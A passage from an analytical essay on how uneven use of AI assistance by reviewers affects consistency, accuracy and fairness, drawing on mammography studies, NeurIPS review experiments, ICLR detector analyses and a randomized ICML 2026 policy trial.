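The hospital loses about twice as much time per mammogram when a junior resident refuses the tool as when a consultant does. If experienced reviewers are the most likely to refuse, as some of the experiments on advice suggest, a panel will lose less time to refusals than the average saving suggests. The readers also saved less time on mammograms that showed cancer (11 seconds) than on those that did not (18 seconds).

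Even automatic timing can mislead without an unaided group for comparison. In a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the AI had marked as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The researchers could not time the radiologists who worked without AI. Some of the difference must be due to normal examinations being easier to read, with or without a label.

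A saving on one step may also be small compared with the whole job. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, studied Norway's screening programme, where two radiologists read every examination. They calculated that replacing one of the two with AI would halve the reading work but reduce the radiologists' total workload by only 4.5 percent, or about 3.3 person-years annually, because reading is quick and radiologists have many other duties. If the AI also raised the share of women called back for further tests from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the extra appointments would take about 4.5 person-years and the programme would need more staff.

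The extra work that AI creates can still be worth doing. In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI acted as an additional reader and sent 1,345 examinations, or 12.4 percent, for another look by a person. At about a minute each, these reviews add up to some 22 hours. A radiologist who refused to do them would have saved the clinic that time, but the reviews led to the diagnosis of 11 more cancers.

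## How uneven use makes the outcome depend on the reviewer

Refusing AI assistance slows an institution's work, but uneven refusal also affects applicants. If reviewers who use the tool, like Adler, give different scores from those who do not, like Brandt, the gap conflicts with the principle that decision-makers should treat like cases alike. Foran (2022), in *The cornerstone of our law*, calls this principle equal treatment and notes that people regularly describe it as a requirement of justice.

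*On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a paper on legal precedent, points out that the principle is empty without a further rule about which similarities matter. A funder might care about a project's quality, its cost and the applicant's record, but it would not care whether the reviewer used an AI assistant.

### Consistency, accuracy and equal treatment of groups

A panel can be consistent and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that choose papers by how many references they contain, so they always agree but don't decide correctly. A panel can also become more accurate but less consistent. If a good tool corrects Adler's scores and Brandt's stay as they were, the panel makes fewer mistakes, but an applicant's result depends more on which reviewer they get.

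Treating like cases alike also differs from treating groups equally. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) defines individual fairness as similar outcomes for similar individuals, and group fairness as similar outcomes for different demographic groups. If a funder assigns applications to reviewers at random, men and women are equally likely to get a reviewer who uses AI, so uneven use need not create a gap between them. But equally good applicants within each group still get different results. A tool that took a point off every older applicant's score would give the same result whoever used it, but would disadvantage older applicants as a group.

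Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two ideals do not conflict in principle. In a passage quoted in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Binns reasons that anyone who wants to remove luck from how goods are distributed must also want consistency. Uneven use of a tool adds this kind of luck.

### How much reviewers disagreed before AI

Long before reviewers had chatbots, an applicant's outcome depended on who reviewed the application. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers in 2021.

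| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted the paper | 99 |
| One accepted it and the other rejected it | 203 |
| Both rejected it | 462 |
| The authors withdrew it after seeing the reviews | 118 |

The committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of the papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1 percent. Of the two committees' 401 decisions to accept, 203, or 50.6 percent, were for papers that the other committee rejected. About half of the accepted papers would therefore have changed if the conference had run the process again.

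Many of these disagreements concerned borderline papers. Area chairs had marked some decisions as able to go either way, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0 percent. They later showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48 percent of responses, stood by the original decision in 45 percent, and thought the other committee was right in 7 percent. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and they reached opposite decisions. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

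The committees disagreed most about the top papers. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Chairs also considered how widely a talk would appeal, so these choices were partly a matter of taste. Still, a funder that supports only a few applications should expect luck to play a larger part than it does at a conference that accepts a quarter of its papers.

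The 2021 figures may overstate the disagreement slightly, because some authors wrote careful replies only to the committee that seemed more favourable. But the 2014 experiment gave a similar result, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26 percent).

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, divided each score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers recognise, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. The last two parts are noise, with a combined variance of 1.51, or a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

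### When partial use adds noise

A tool can reduce this noise if it brings its users' scores closer together. But while only some reviewers use it, the score gap also adds noise. Suppose a funder picks a reviewer at random to score one application. Let *p* be the chance that this reviewer is aided, *s*ₐ the standard deviation of the scores aided reviewers would give the application, *s*ᵤ the standard deviation for unaided reviewers, and *D* the score gap.

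The average score across all reviewers is *pD* above the unaided average. Aided reviewers are therefore (1 − *p*)*D* above the overall average, and unaided reviewers are *pD* below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the size of each group gives

*p*(1 − *p*)²*D*² + (1 − *p*)*p*²*D*² = *p*(1 − *p*)*D*²

Adding the variation within each group gives the total variance:

*V*(*p*) = *p* × *s*ₐ² + (1 − *p*) × *s*ᵤ² + *p*(1 − *p*) × *D*²

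Suppose unaided reviewers give the application 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and aided reviewers give it 7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. These numbers are invented, although the unaided standard deviation is close to what NeurIPS found in 2014. The last two columns of the table show the average squared error, which is the variance plus the squared distance between the average score and the right one.

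| Share of reviewers aided | Variance | Squared error if 7 is right | Squared error if 6 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.06 | 1.62 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 0.995 | 1.245 | 1.245 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
| 100% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.49 |

The noise halves when every reviewer uses the tool, but rises slightly when only a quarter of them do. A funder that ran a pilot with a quarter of its reviewers could therefore conclude that the tool makes scores less consistent, when full use would make them much more consistent.

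In general, the first few users add noise when

*D*² > *s*ᵤ² − *s*ₐ²

Each new user reduces variance by *s*ᵤ² − *s*ₐ², because aided scores vary less, but the first few also add nearly the whole of *D*². In the example, *D*² is 1 and the reduction is only 0.51, so noise rises at first. It returns to its original level only when *p* reaches 1 − 0.51 ÷ 1, or 49 percent. If the gap *D* were 2 points, 87 percent of reviewers would have to use AI before noise returned to that level. If it were half a point, noise would fall from the first user onwards.

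The effect may be smaller than a full point. Kim and colleagues found that allowing limited use of language models at ICML had almost no effect on scores. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises an analysis of ICLR 2024 that linked AI-assisted reviews to slightly more lenient scores.

The gap can also include differences between reviewers that have nothing to do with the tool. If strict reviewers are more likely to refuse it, aided reviewers will give higher scores even if the tool changes nobody's mind. The strict and lenient reviewers would then have disagreed before the tool arrived, so the formula would overestimate how much noise adoption has added.

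The last two columns show why consistency and accuracy need to be measured separately. If the right score is 7, the first reviewers to use AI make the panel more accurate but less consistent. If the right score is 6, the most consistent panel is also the least accurate.

### What an applicant's chances look like

Suppose three reviewers score the same application and it passes if their average is at least 6.5. As before, unaided reviewers give it 6 on average and aided reviewers 7. If scores follow a bell curve and reviewers' errors are independent, the chances of passing are as follows.

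| Aided members of the panel | Average score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 19% |
| 1 | 6.33 | 38% |
| 2 | 6.67 | 64% |
| 3 | 7.00 | 89% |

With one aided member, for example, the panel's average has a variance of (1 + 1 + 0.49) ÷ 9, or 0.28, and a standard deviation of 0.53. The pass mark is 0.17 points above the expected average, about a third of a standard deviation. On a bell curve, 38 percent of results fall above that point.

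If half of all reviewers use the tool and the funder assigns them at random, one application in eight goes to three unaided reviewers and one in eight to three aided ones. A slightly better application, which unaided reviewers would score at 6.5 on average, has a 50 percent chance of passing with an unaided panel, which is lower than the weaker application's chance with three aided reviewers.

Officials who decide alone have no colleagues to average out the difference. With the same scores and pass mark, a case would pass 31 percent of the time with an unaided official and 76 percent with an aided one.

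A funder might reply that the draw is fair because every applicant has the same chance of an aided panel. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to applying this idea to hiring, because some candidates are better qualified and so have stronger claims. The same objection applies to grant applications. A lottery might be a fair way to choose between two equally good projects, but here the draw can put the weaker project ahead. The funder also never decided to hold a lottery; one arises because some reviewers refuse AI assistance.

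### When use depends on the applicant

The formula assumes that every application has the same chance of getting a reviewer who uses AI. But reviewers may use it more often for some kinds of case, such as long files or projects outside their own field. Uneven use would then consistently favour some applicants instead of only adding random noise.

Suppose reviewers use the tool on 80 percent of biology applications and 20 percent of history applications. If the score gap is 1 point in both fields, equally good biologists will score 0.6 points higher on average, because

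difference between groups = (share aided in one group − share aided in the other) × *D*

With the three-member panel and pass mark from the example, a biologist would have a 74 percent chance of passing and an equally good historian 31 percent. A historian who applied every year would face the same disadvantage each time, whereas random differences would tend to even out over many applications.

This can happen even if no reviewer treats biologists and historians differently, as long as the biology reviewers like the tool more than the history reviewers do. Much of the racial gap that Albright found in Kentucky's bail decisions arose this way.

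The type of unfairness changes too. *Equality and Justice* (2025) describes an unpublished manuscript by the legal scholar Markel that separates three ways sentencing can violate equal treatment. Discriminatory decisions depend on race or another protected characteristic, arbitrary decisions depend on something irrelevant such as the defendant's name, and random decisions depend on neither. Uneven use on its own is closest to a random violation, but if use differs between racial groups, applicants may experience it as discrimination, whatever the reviewers intended.

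A tool can also produce a gap between groups when everyone uses it equally, if it raises scores more in one field than in another. Measuring only how often reviewers use the tool would miss this.

### How discussion spreads one member's view

When reviewers meet to discuss a case, those who used the tool can pass its influence on to colleagues who refused it. Suppose Adler comes to a three-member panel with a score of 7 and a page of fluent, AI-assisted arguments. The two unaided members had each given 6, and each moves halfway towards Adler's score. The panel's average rises from 6.33 to 6.67, the same as if two of the three had used the tool. The chance of passing rises from 38 to about 63 percent, but the log still lists only one user.

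Although the members' scores are now closer together, a panel without Adler would have stayed near 6, so equally good applications can still get very different results. A manager who sees only one panel could be wrongly reassured, because agreement within a panel is poor evidence that panels agree with each other. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterwards. Beygelzimer and colleagues also cite research by Fogelholm and colleagues on medical grant proposals, in which panel discussion did not make reviews more reliable.

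Discussion could also weaken the tool's influence. An unaided reviewer who has read the whole application might point out that the AI-written summary misread the budget, and Adler might lower the score. This depends partly on how willing people are to challenge a confident colleague. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which concerns advice from several AI systems, notes that disagreement among advisers can improve accuracy, but that pressure to conform can let the majority's advice dominate. The only unaided member of a panel may find it hardest to object, even if no one else has noticed the mistake.

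### Consistent and wrong together

If every reviewer used the same tool, the score gap would disappear, but averaging their scores might improve accuracy less. Averaging helps only to the extent that reviewers' errors differ, and reviewers who rely on the same tool may share its errors.

Suppose the application's correct score is 6, which should fail, but the AI-written summary leaves out a flaw that should lower the score by a point. Three unaided reviewers pass the application 19 percent of the time, and nine pass it only 7 percent of the time, because their errors cancel out. Three aided reviewers pass it 89 percent of the time, and nine pass it 98 percent of the time, because adding reviewers who rely on the same summary does not cancel out the tool's mistake.

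Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, express this trade-off as a condition. They consider a checklist of common problems that a language model fills in for each paper and every reviewer sees. The checklist reduces error only if the variance it removes is greater than the square of the bias it adds. In the present example, with a panel of *m* reviewers, full use reduces error if

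(*s*ᵤ² − *s*ₐ²) ÷ *m* > *D*²

If unaided reviewers are right on average, the tool helps a single reviewer when it shifts scores by less than 0.71 points, and a panel of three when it shifts them by less than 0.41. Larger panels have less to gain because averaging their scores already cancels out much of the noise.

Liu and colleagues tested their checklist on language models simulating reviewers. It reduced the error of a three-member committee by 58 percent on NeurIPS papers and 21 percent on ICLR papers. Matching that accuracy without the checklist took a committee of about ten for NeurIPS papers and five for ICLR papers. In a small experiment, 20 people ranked sets of three papers, and the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 48 to 22 percent with the checklist. These results suggest that a shared aid can improve accuracy enough to justify its bias on the small panels most institutions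 use. However, the simulation defined the right score as the average score from many unaided reviewers, so it could not show whether the checklist corrected mistakes they all made.

Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers share opinions that people do not. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers, and the agents' reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Some of this agreement could reflect real qualities that people overlook. But Baumann and colleagues also raised AI scores by 0.45 points on average by having a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, so the AI reviewers were responding at least partly to style. If everyone on a panel relied on AI reviewers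 like these, one rewrite could influence the whole panel.

Using different chatbots might not solve the problem. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites research in which decisions became more uniform even though the algorithms shared only some components. Baumann and colleagues tested AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

These agents wrote whole reviews, so their errors probably overlap more than those of people who use AI for help. People also share errors without AI, and a tool can reduce the overlap. *Tool and Trainer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the first, novices who had AI assistance only in training shared more errors than those who had it only while diagnosing. In the second, AI assistance on earlier scans reduced the errors novices shared when they later worked alone. Whether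 a tool makes people's mistakes more alike therefore depends on when they use it, and presumably on how good it is.

Cortes and Lawrence argue that if errors are inevitable, it may be better for them to vary, because variation can stop a panel from rejecting the same type of paper every time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which institutions all use one model and repeat its errors.

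Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate this danger. If the number of places is fixed, a shared algorithm rejects as many people as a mixture of algorithms would, though not necessarily the same people. It may also make discrimination easier to detect, because the results follow directly from a single ranking. But they accept that if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, using only one is certain to exclude a group. They also take seriously the information lost when one evaluator replaces several independent ones. Combining several algorithms into one could recover that information, but they are unsure how practical this is.

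An AI tool's consistent mistakes are easier to find and correct than scattered ones, but only if someone compares the grant panel's decisions with what happened afterwards. A funder cannot do this for rejected projects, so a tool could underrate the same kind of project for years without anyone noticing.

### Disagreement worth keeping

Some institutions do not want their reviewers to agree too closely, so they put an economist and a physician on the same panel because each will notice things the other misses. *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2022) argues that researchers who treat low agreement as a failure of peer review overlook that reviewers can reasonably disagree about how to interpret and apply its criteria. On this view, a panel that already tolerates so much disagreement has little reason to worry if a few members use AI.

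Reviewers notice different things. Liu and colleagues compared the criticisms that the two NeurIPS committees made in 2021 and estimated that one reviewer raises only about 6 percent of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would eventually find. But not all of this variety is useful. A language model judged that the papers clearly refuted 18 percent of the specific criticisms it could check, though it used the final versions of the papers, so authors may have fixed some of those problems after the review.

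Reviewers can also agree about an application's strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (Lee, 2015) describes how reviewers have to turn several criteria into a single score. Suppose two reviewers both rate a project 9 for originality and 5 for rigour. One counts originality twice as heavily and gives it 7.7, while the other counts rigour twice as heavily and gives it 6.3. Both can defend their priorities, but the applicant's score depends on which reviewer the funder happened to choose. If the funder has a view about how much originality matters, it could tell its reviewers.

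One way to tell useful disagreement from arbitrary differences is to ask whether a reviewer could give the source of the difference as a reason. Brandt can write that the sample is too small, and the applicant can answer, but Adler cannot write that the application deserves an extra point because the tool was open. If the tool led Adler to a real strength that Brandt missed, that strength is a good reason, and the panel benefits from hearing it. The rest of the gap comes only from Adler seeing a high suggested score before reading the application, and it gives the panel nothing to discuss.

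Even if aided and unaided reviewers bring usefully different perspectives, that does not justify leaving the mix on each panel to chance. Suppose a third of all reviewers use the tool. If the funder ignores this when it forms three-member panels, the variance of a panel's average score is 0.35 in the example, slightly more than the 0.33 of a panel with no AI. If the funder instead puts exactly one aided reviewer on every panel, the variance falls to 0.28. Total AI use is the same, but every panel now includes both perspectives, and the application has a 38 percent chance of passing whichever panel it goes to.

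## What trials in peer review and admissions found

The examples above use an invented one-point score gap. The effect of uneven use on a real applicant depends on the actual gap, which machine-learning conferences have done the most to measure.

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examined all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to the 2024 ICLR conference. Reviewers wrote these reports about a year after ChatGPT appeared. ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so outsiders can study how it makes decisions.

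The researchers did not know which reviewers had used AI, so they ran every review through GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates the probability that a person wrote a text. They counted a review as AI-assisted if that probability was below one half. The detector flagged 17.4 percent of the reviews. It had also flagged about 1.7 percent of ICLR reviews from the years before ChatGPT, which must have been mistakes. After adjusting for that error rate, the researchers estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8 percent of the reviews. The true share may be higher, because the detector also misses some AI text and they did not correct for that. About half of all papers had at least one flagged review.

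The researchers then compared flagged and unflagged reviews of the same paper. Scores in the flagged reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). When two reviews gave the same paper different scores and only one was AI-assisted, the AI-assisted review had the higher score 53.4 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no gap.

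To find out whether the slightly higher scores changed decisions, Russo Latona and colleagues paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. For example, if a paper received a 5 and a 6 from human reviewers and an 8 from an AI-assisted reviewer, its partner had to have three human reviews, including a 5 and a 6. The third score could be anything. If several papers qualified, the researchers chose the one whose abstract and reviews were closest in content, as measured by software that turns text into numbers. This produced 2,580 pairs. ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often than their partners. For borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

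Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) later published the work in a journal under the same title. They added open-source detectors and reported the same main figures.

### Whether AI caused the higher scores

Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. ICLR's reviewers chose whether to use AI, so part of the gap could come from strict reviewers like Brandt refusing it. Reviewers who are short of time or working outside their field might also be more likely to use a chatbot and to avoid a harsh score they would have to defend.

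The acceptance result is weaker still. The paired papers were often not very alike. Only 19.6 percent of pairs shared a keyword, though just 1.0 percent of random pairs did. The method also assumes that both papers in a pair were equally likely to get the AI-assisted review. Russo Latona and colleagues calculated that the borderline result would stop being statistically significant if the chances were 52 percent for one paper and 48 percent for the other. A difference that small could easily arise if, in some research area, reviewers use AI slightly more and area chairs accept slightly more papers. The borderline group was also the only one of seven score bands in which the difference in acceptance was significant.

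Other errors could hide part of a real effect. The detector must have missed some AI-assisted reviews and counted them as "human", which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. GPTZero also cannot distinguish a reviewer who asked a chatbot to correct the grammar from one who pasted in the paper and copied the verdict. If only the second kind of use raises scores, the 0.14 gap is an average across reviews with a larger gap and reviews with none.

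Later data from the same conference show a similar pattern. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, used a different detection method on reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and allowed for differences between research areas. AI-assisted reviews gave 0.25 points more than human ones to papers written without detectable AI, and 0.63 points more to papers written with it. When Sharma and colleagues took the quality of the papers into account, they found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient to weak papers in general, and that more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. This could explain the larger gap without AI favouring its own prose. Russo Latona and colleagues had also found more leniency towards weak papers, with a gap of 0.45 points on papers to which another human reviewer had given the lowest possible score.

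AI is known for polite output, so it could plausibly be lenient towards weak papers. But these reviewers, too, had chosen whether to use AI, and a larger sample does not solve the problem of self-selection.

### The ICML 2026 trial

Random assignment solves this problem. In 2026 ICML randomly assigned some of its papers and reviewers to one of the two rules described earlier, which Kim and colleagues call the conservative and permissive policies. The conservative policy bans AI assistance. Even the permissive policy didn't let reviewers ask AI to judge a paper, so the trial tests only limited help.

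The first of two randomisations covered 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed reviewers to use AI within these limits. ICML switched 1,686 of them, a tenth, to the conservative policy and kept the other 15,191 under the permissive one. Only reviewers working under the ban read the switched papers. The remaining papers could have reviewers of both kinds.

The second trial concerned reviewers and included only those who had said they would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed AI. ICML randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Each of 940 papers had at least one review from each group, so Kim and colleagues could compare reviews of the same paper written under different rules.

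| | Switched to the ban | Kept under the permissive policy | Permissive minus conservative, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

Only review length clearly changed. Reviews were about 7 percent longer for papers under the permissive policy, and they were also longer in the within-paper comparison. The 95 percent interval for the within-paper difference in scores was −0.067 to 0.071.

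Area chairs rated the quality of reviews slightly higher for papers under the permissive policy, but the difference disappeared in the within-paper comparison, which had ratings for 560 papers. About half of the paper-level difference also disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for review length. They cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had padded with useless text, so the chairs may have been rewarding length.

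### What the null result rules out

Permitting limited help at ICML changed the average score by at most about 0.07 points in either direction, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.7 in papers' average scores. This policy therefore did not cause anything like the one-point gap in the invented example. The paper-level figures also imply that its effect on a paper's chance of acceptance was somewhere between a decrease of about 2.7 percentage points and an increase of about 1.7.

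Of the two comparisons, the paper-level one is closer to the case of Adler and Brandt. Reviewers who had asked for the ban could read any paper, while those who had asked to use AI could read only the kept papers. The two sets of papers therefore had reviewers who differed in both their attitude to AI and the rule they followed. If people who want AI were much more generous than people who refuse it, the kept papers should have scored higher, but they did not. On average, an author at ICML had little reason to care which policy applied to their paper.

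The within-paper comparison is less informative about committed refusers, because none of them took part. Brandt would have asked for the ban, so the trial cannot show what would happen if a conference persuaded Brandt to use AI.

An average change near zero can also hide increases and decreases that cancel out, for example if AI help raised the scores of well-written papers and lowered those of badly written ones. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of papers' scores under the two policies. This makes large opposite shifts less likely but does not rule them out, because papers can swap scores without changing the distribution. The trial's main outcomes did not include how closely reviewers of the same paper agreed, so it does not show whether AI help reduces noise.

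### From the effect of a policy to the effect of AI

ICML randomised policies, but reviewers decided whether to follow them. In the survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, compared with 91.5 percent under the permissive policy, a difference of 69 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also ran 500 reviews from each randomised group through Pangram, another AI detector. It classified 48.2 percent of reviews from the group under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent from the permissive group, a difference of only 12.8 points.

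The two measures count different things. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes the review alone is a user in the survey, but Pangram should classify the text as human. Both measures show that the policy changed behaviour, so reviewers did not simply ignore it. But if it changed the behaviour of only 13 reviewers in 100, even a large effect of AI on those 13 would hardly show in the average. To estimate the effect on the people whose use changed, we can divide:

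effect of using AI = effect of the policy ÷ difference in use

The table applies this to the upper end of each interval to show the largest increase in scores consistent with the trial's results. The third row compares papers instead of reviewers. The published averages imply an interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.05 for the paper-level difference in scores. Pangram classified 58.8 percent of the reviews of switched papers as human-written, compared with 37.0 percent for kept papers.

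| Comparison | Largest likely effect of the policy | Difference in use | Largest likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same paper, use from the survey | 0.071 | 69.0 points | 0.10 |
| Same paper, use from the detector | 0.071 | 12.8 points | 0.55 |
| Switched and kept papers, use from the detector | 0.05 | 21.8 points | 0.23 |

A gap of 0.10 on a six-point scale is negligible, but one of 0.55 would determine whether many borderline papers were accepted. By the formula for partial use, the smaller gap would add at most 0.0025 to the variance of scores.

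The division assumes that the policy changed scores only by changing whether people used AI. A ban that also made reviewers read more carefully, and mark harder as a result, would break this assumption. The division also assumes that the ban led nobody to use AI who would otherwise have avoided it, and that one reviewer's use of AI did not influence another's score for the same paper. Discussion might well break the last assumption by bringing the two scores closer together, which would hide part of the gap. The third row also assumes that the two pools of reviewers were equally generous to begin with.

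The use rates are uncertain too. The survey's respondents were volunteers, and many had chosen their policy, so they probably differed more in their use than the randomised reviewers, who would have accepted either policy. That would make 0.10 too low. A detector that makes mistakes in both directions shrinks the difference between the groups, which would make 0.55 too high. But 500 reviews per group is a small sample, and the true difference in what Pangram would flag could be as little as 7 points, which would raise the limit to about one point.

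The trial therefore does not contradict the observational studies on scores. ICLR's scale covers nine points and ICML's covers five, so the 0.14 points found at ICLR 2024 correspond to about 0.08 at ICML, which is consistent with all three rows. The 0.25 points that Sharma and colleagues found correspond to 0.14 on ICML's scale, which is consistent with two of the three.

The acceptance figures from ICML and ICLR are harder to reconcile. If Pangram's detections are accurate, kept papers had on average about 0.8 more AI-assisted reviews each than switched papers. If every such review raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, as estimated at ICLR 2024, the acceptance rate for kept papers should have been about 2.6 points higher. ICML accepted them at a slightly lower rate, and a 2.6-point increase is outside the trial's likely range for the difference. The ICLR estimate was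 imprecise, so both results could fit a smaller effect, but they could also fit if AI assistance did not cause the higher acceptance at ICLR.

Kept papers often had some reviewers working under the ban, which weakens the paper-level comparison. Kim and colleagues therefore grouped papers by the share of their reviewers who had the permissive policy (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all). The results were similar in every group, which makes it less likely that the mix of reviewers was hiding a large effect. But ICML did not set these shares at random. They depended on which reviewers suited which papers, so a difference between research areas could have cancelled out a real effect.

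A better test would randomise AI use itself. NeurIPS designed an experiment for its 2026 meeting that does this paper by paper. A participating reviewer works without AI on some papers, with an open-ended chatbot on others and with a more structured one on the rest. Because the same person reviews both with and without AI, differences between the Adlers and the Brandts don't skew the comparison. Reviewers can still decline to open the chatbot, or consult their own when they are supposed to work without AI.

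### Comments that arrive after the review

At ICML, reviewers could consult AI while they were still deciding. The tool ICLR tried for its 2025 meeting sent comments about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. It checked the review for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks, and suggested improvements. It had no access to the scores and did not evaluate the paper.

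Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of this tool, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to get comments, and 18,946 received them. The other selected reviews got none, mostly because the tool found nothing to improve. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received comments and 9.4 percent of those in the control group, so the comments seem to have led to about 17 more revisions per 100 reviews.

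The revisions made reviews more specific. One reviewer had written only that a paper's application focus was limited. After receiving the tool's comment, the reviewer added a question about how the method might work for other visual tasks. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. Thakkar and colleagues had picked these reviews from reviewers who adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions, so the result reflects what the tool can do for a willing user. Across all reviews selected for comments, length increased by an average of 14 words more than in the control group.

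Reviewers left almost three quarters of the reviews unchanged. This is disuse in the neutral sense, but it may not have been a mistake. The tool sent three or four comments on a typical review, many of them asking for more detail, and a reviewer could reasonably think that the paper's authors would understand the original review. In the interviews described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that these reviewers questioned how substantive the suggestions were even when they thought them relevant. Time probably mattered too, since reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise than those who submitted close to the deadline.

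The comments had no significant effect on how much reviewers changed their scores. ICLR accepted 32.3 percent of papers for which at least one reviewer had been selected to get comments and 30.8 percent of the others, which was also not a significant difference. But a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. The figures are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 3 percentage points, which is as large as the effect that Russo Latona and colleagues reported for AI-assisted reviews. The tool's design, more than the statistics, makes a large effect unlikely, because a request to be specific gives a reviewer no reason to like the paper more.

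Even a complete AI review may change few minds if it is provided separately from the human reviews. At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, organisers placed a clearly labelled AI review next to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that most reviewers said it had not changed their evaluation.

### When AI writes the whole review

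Some reviewers have AI write the entire review, and the differences are much larger in these cases. A third party labeled all 75,800 reviews of papers under review at ICLR 2026 and classified 21 percent as written by AI. Baumann and colleagues used these labels and measured how similar the reviews were to one another with the cosine similarity of their texts, which is close to 1 when two texts discuss the same things in the same language.

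For reviews of different papers, the average similarity was 0.486 among the AI-written reviews and 0.467 among the rest. The difference was modest (d = 0.29) but appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas. It was larger for the AI agents mentioned earlier, which reviewed 60 of the papers. Across different papers, the similarity was 0.470 for human reviewers, 0.553 for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and 0.646 for one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. For reviews of the same paper, the average was 0.811 for humans and 0.882 for the agents.

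Stock phrases are part of the reason. The Claude agent used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1 percent. Similar wording does not prove similar opinions, but the difference grew when the researchers looked only at the weaknesses and questions, where reviewers mostly give their opinions.

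The agents also gave higher scores, averaging 6.1 for the Claude agent and 7.3 for the GPT-5.1 agent, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. These gaps of two or three points are far larger than the 0.14 points at ICLR 2024, where the reviews were a mixture of polished human text and heavier AI use. Sharma and colleagues had AI write reviews from start to finish, and the scores were too close together to separate good papers from bad ones. People who only used AI for help were much less lenient than the fully AI-written reviews. The score gap therefore seems to depend on how much of the judgment a reviewer delegates. That would explain why ICML found almost no gap, since its permissive policy kept the judgment with the reviewer.

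Baumann and colleagues also checked which scores better predicted ICLR's decisions, using 8,015 papers that had both human and AI-written reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI score about 71 percent, counting ties as half. This is limited evidence for human judgment, because most papers had more human than AI-written reviews, and an average of several scores predicts better than a single one. Area chairs also read the reviews before deciding. If they recognised AI text and gave it less weight, its scores would predict their decisions less well even if the scores were sound.

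### Two scores for the same college applicant

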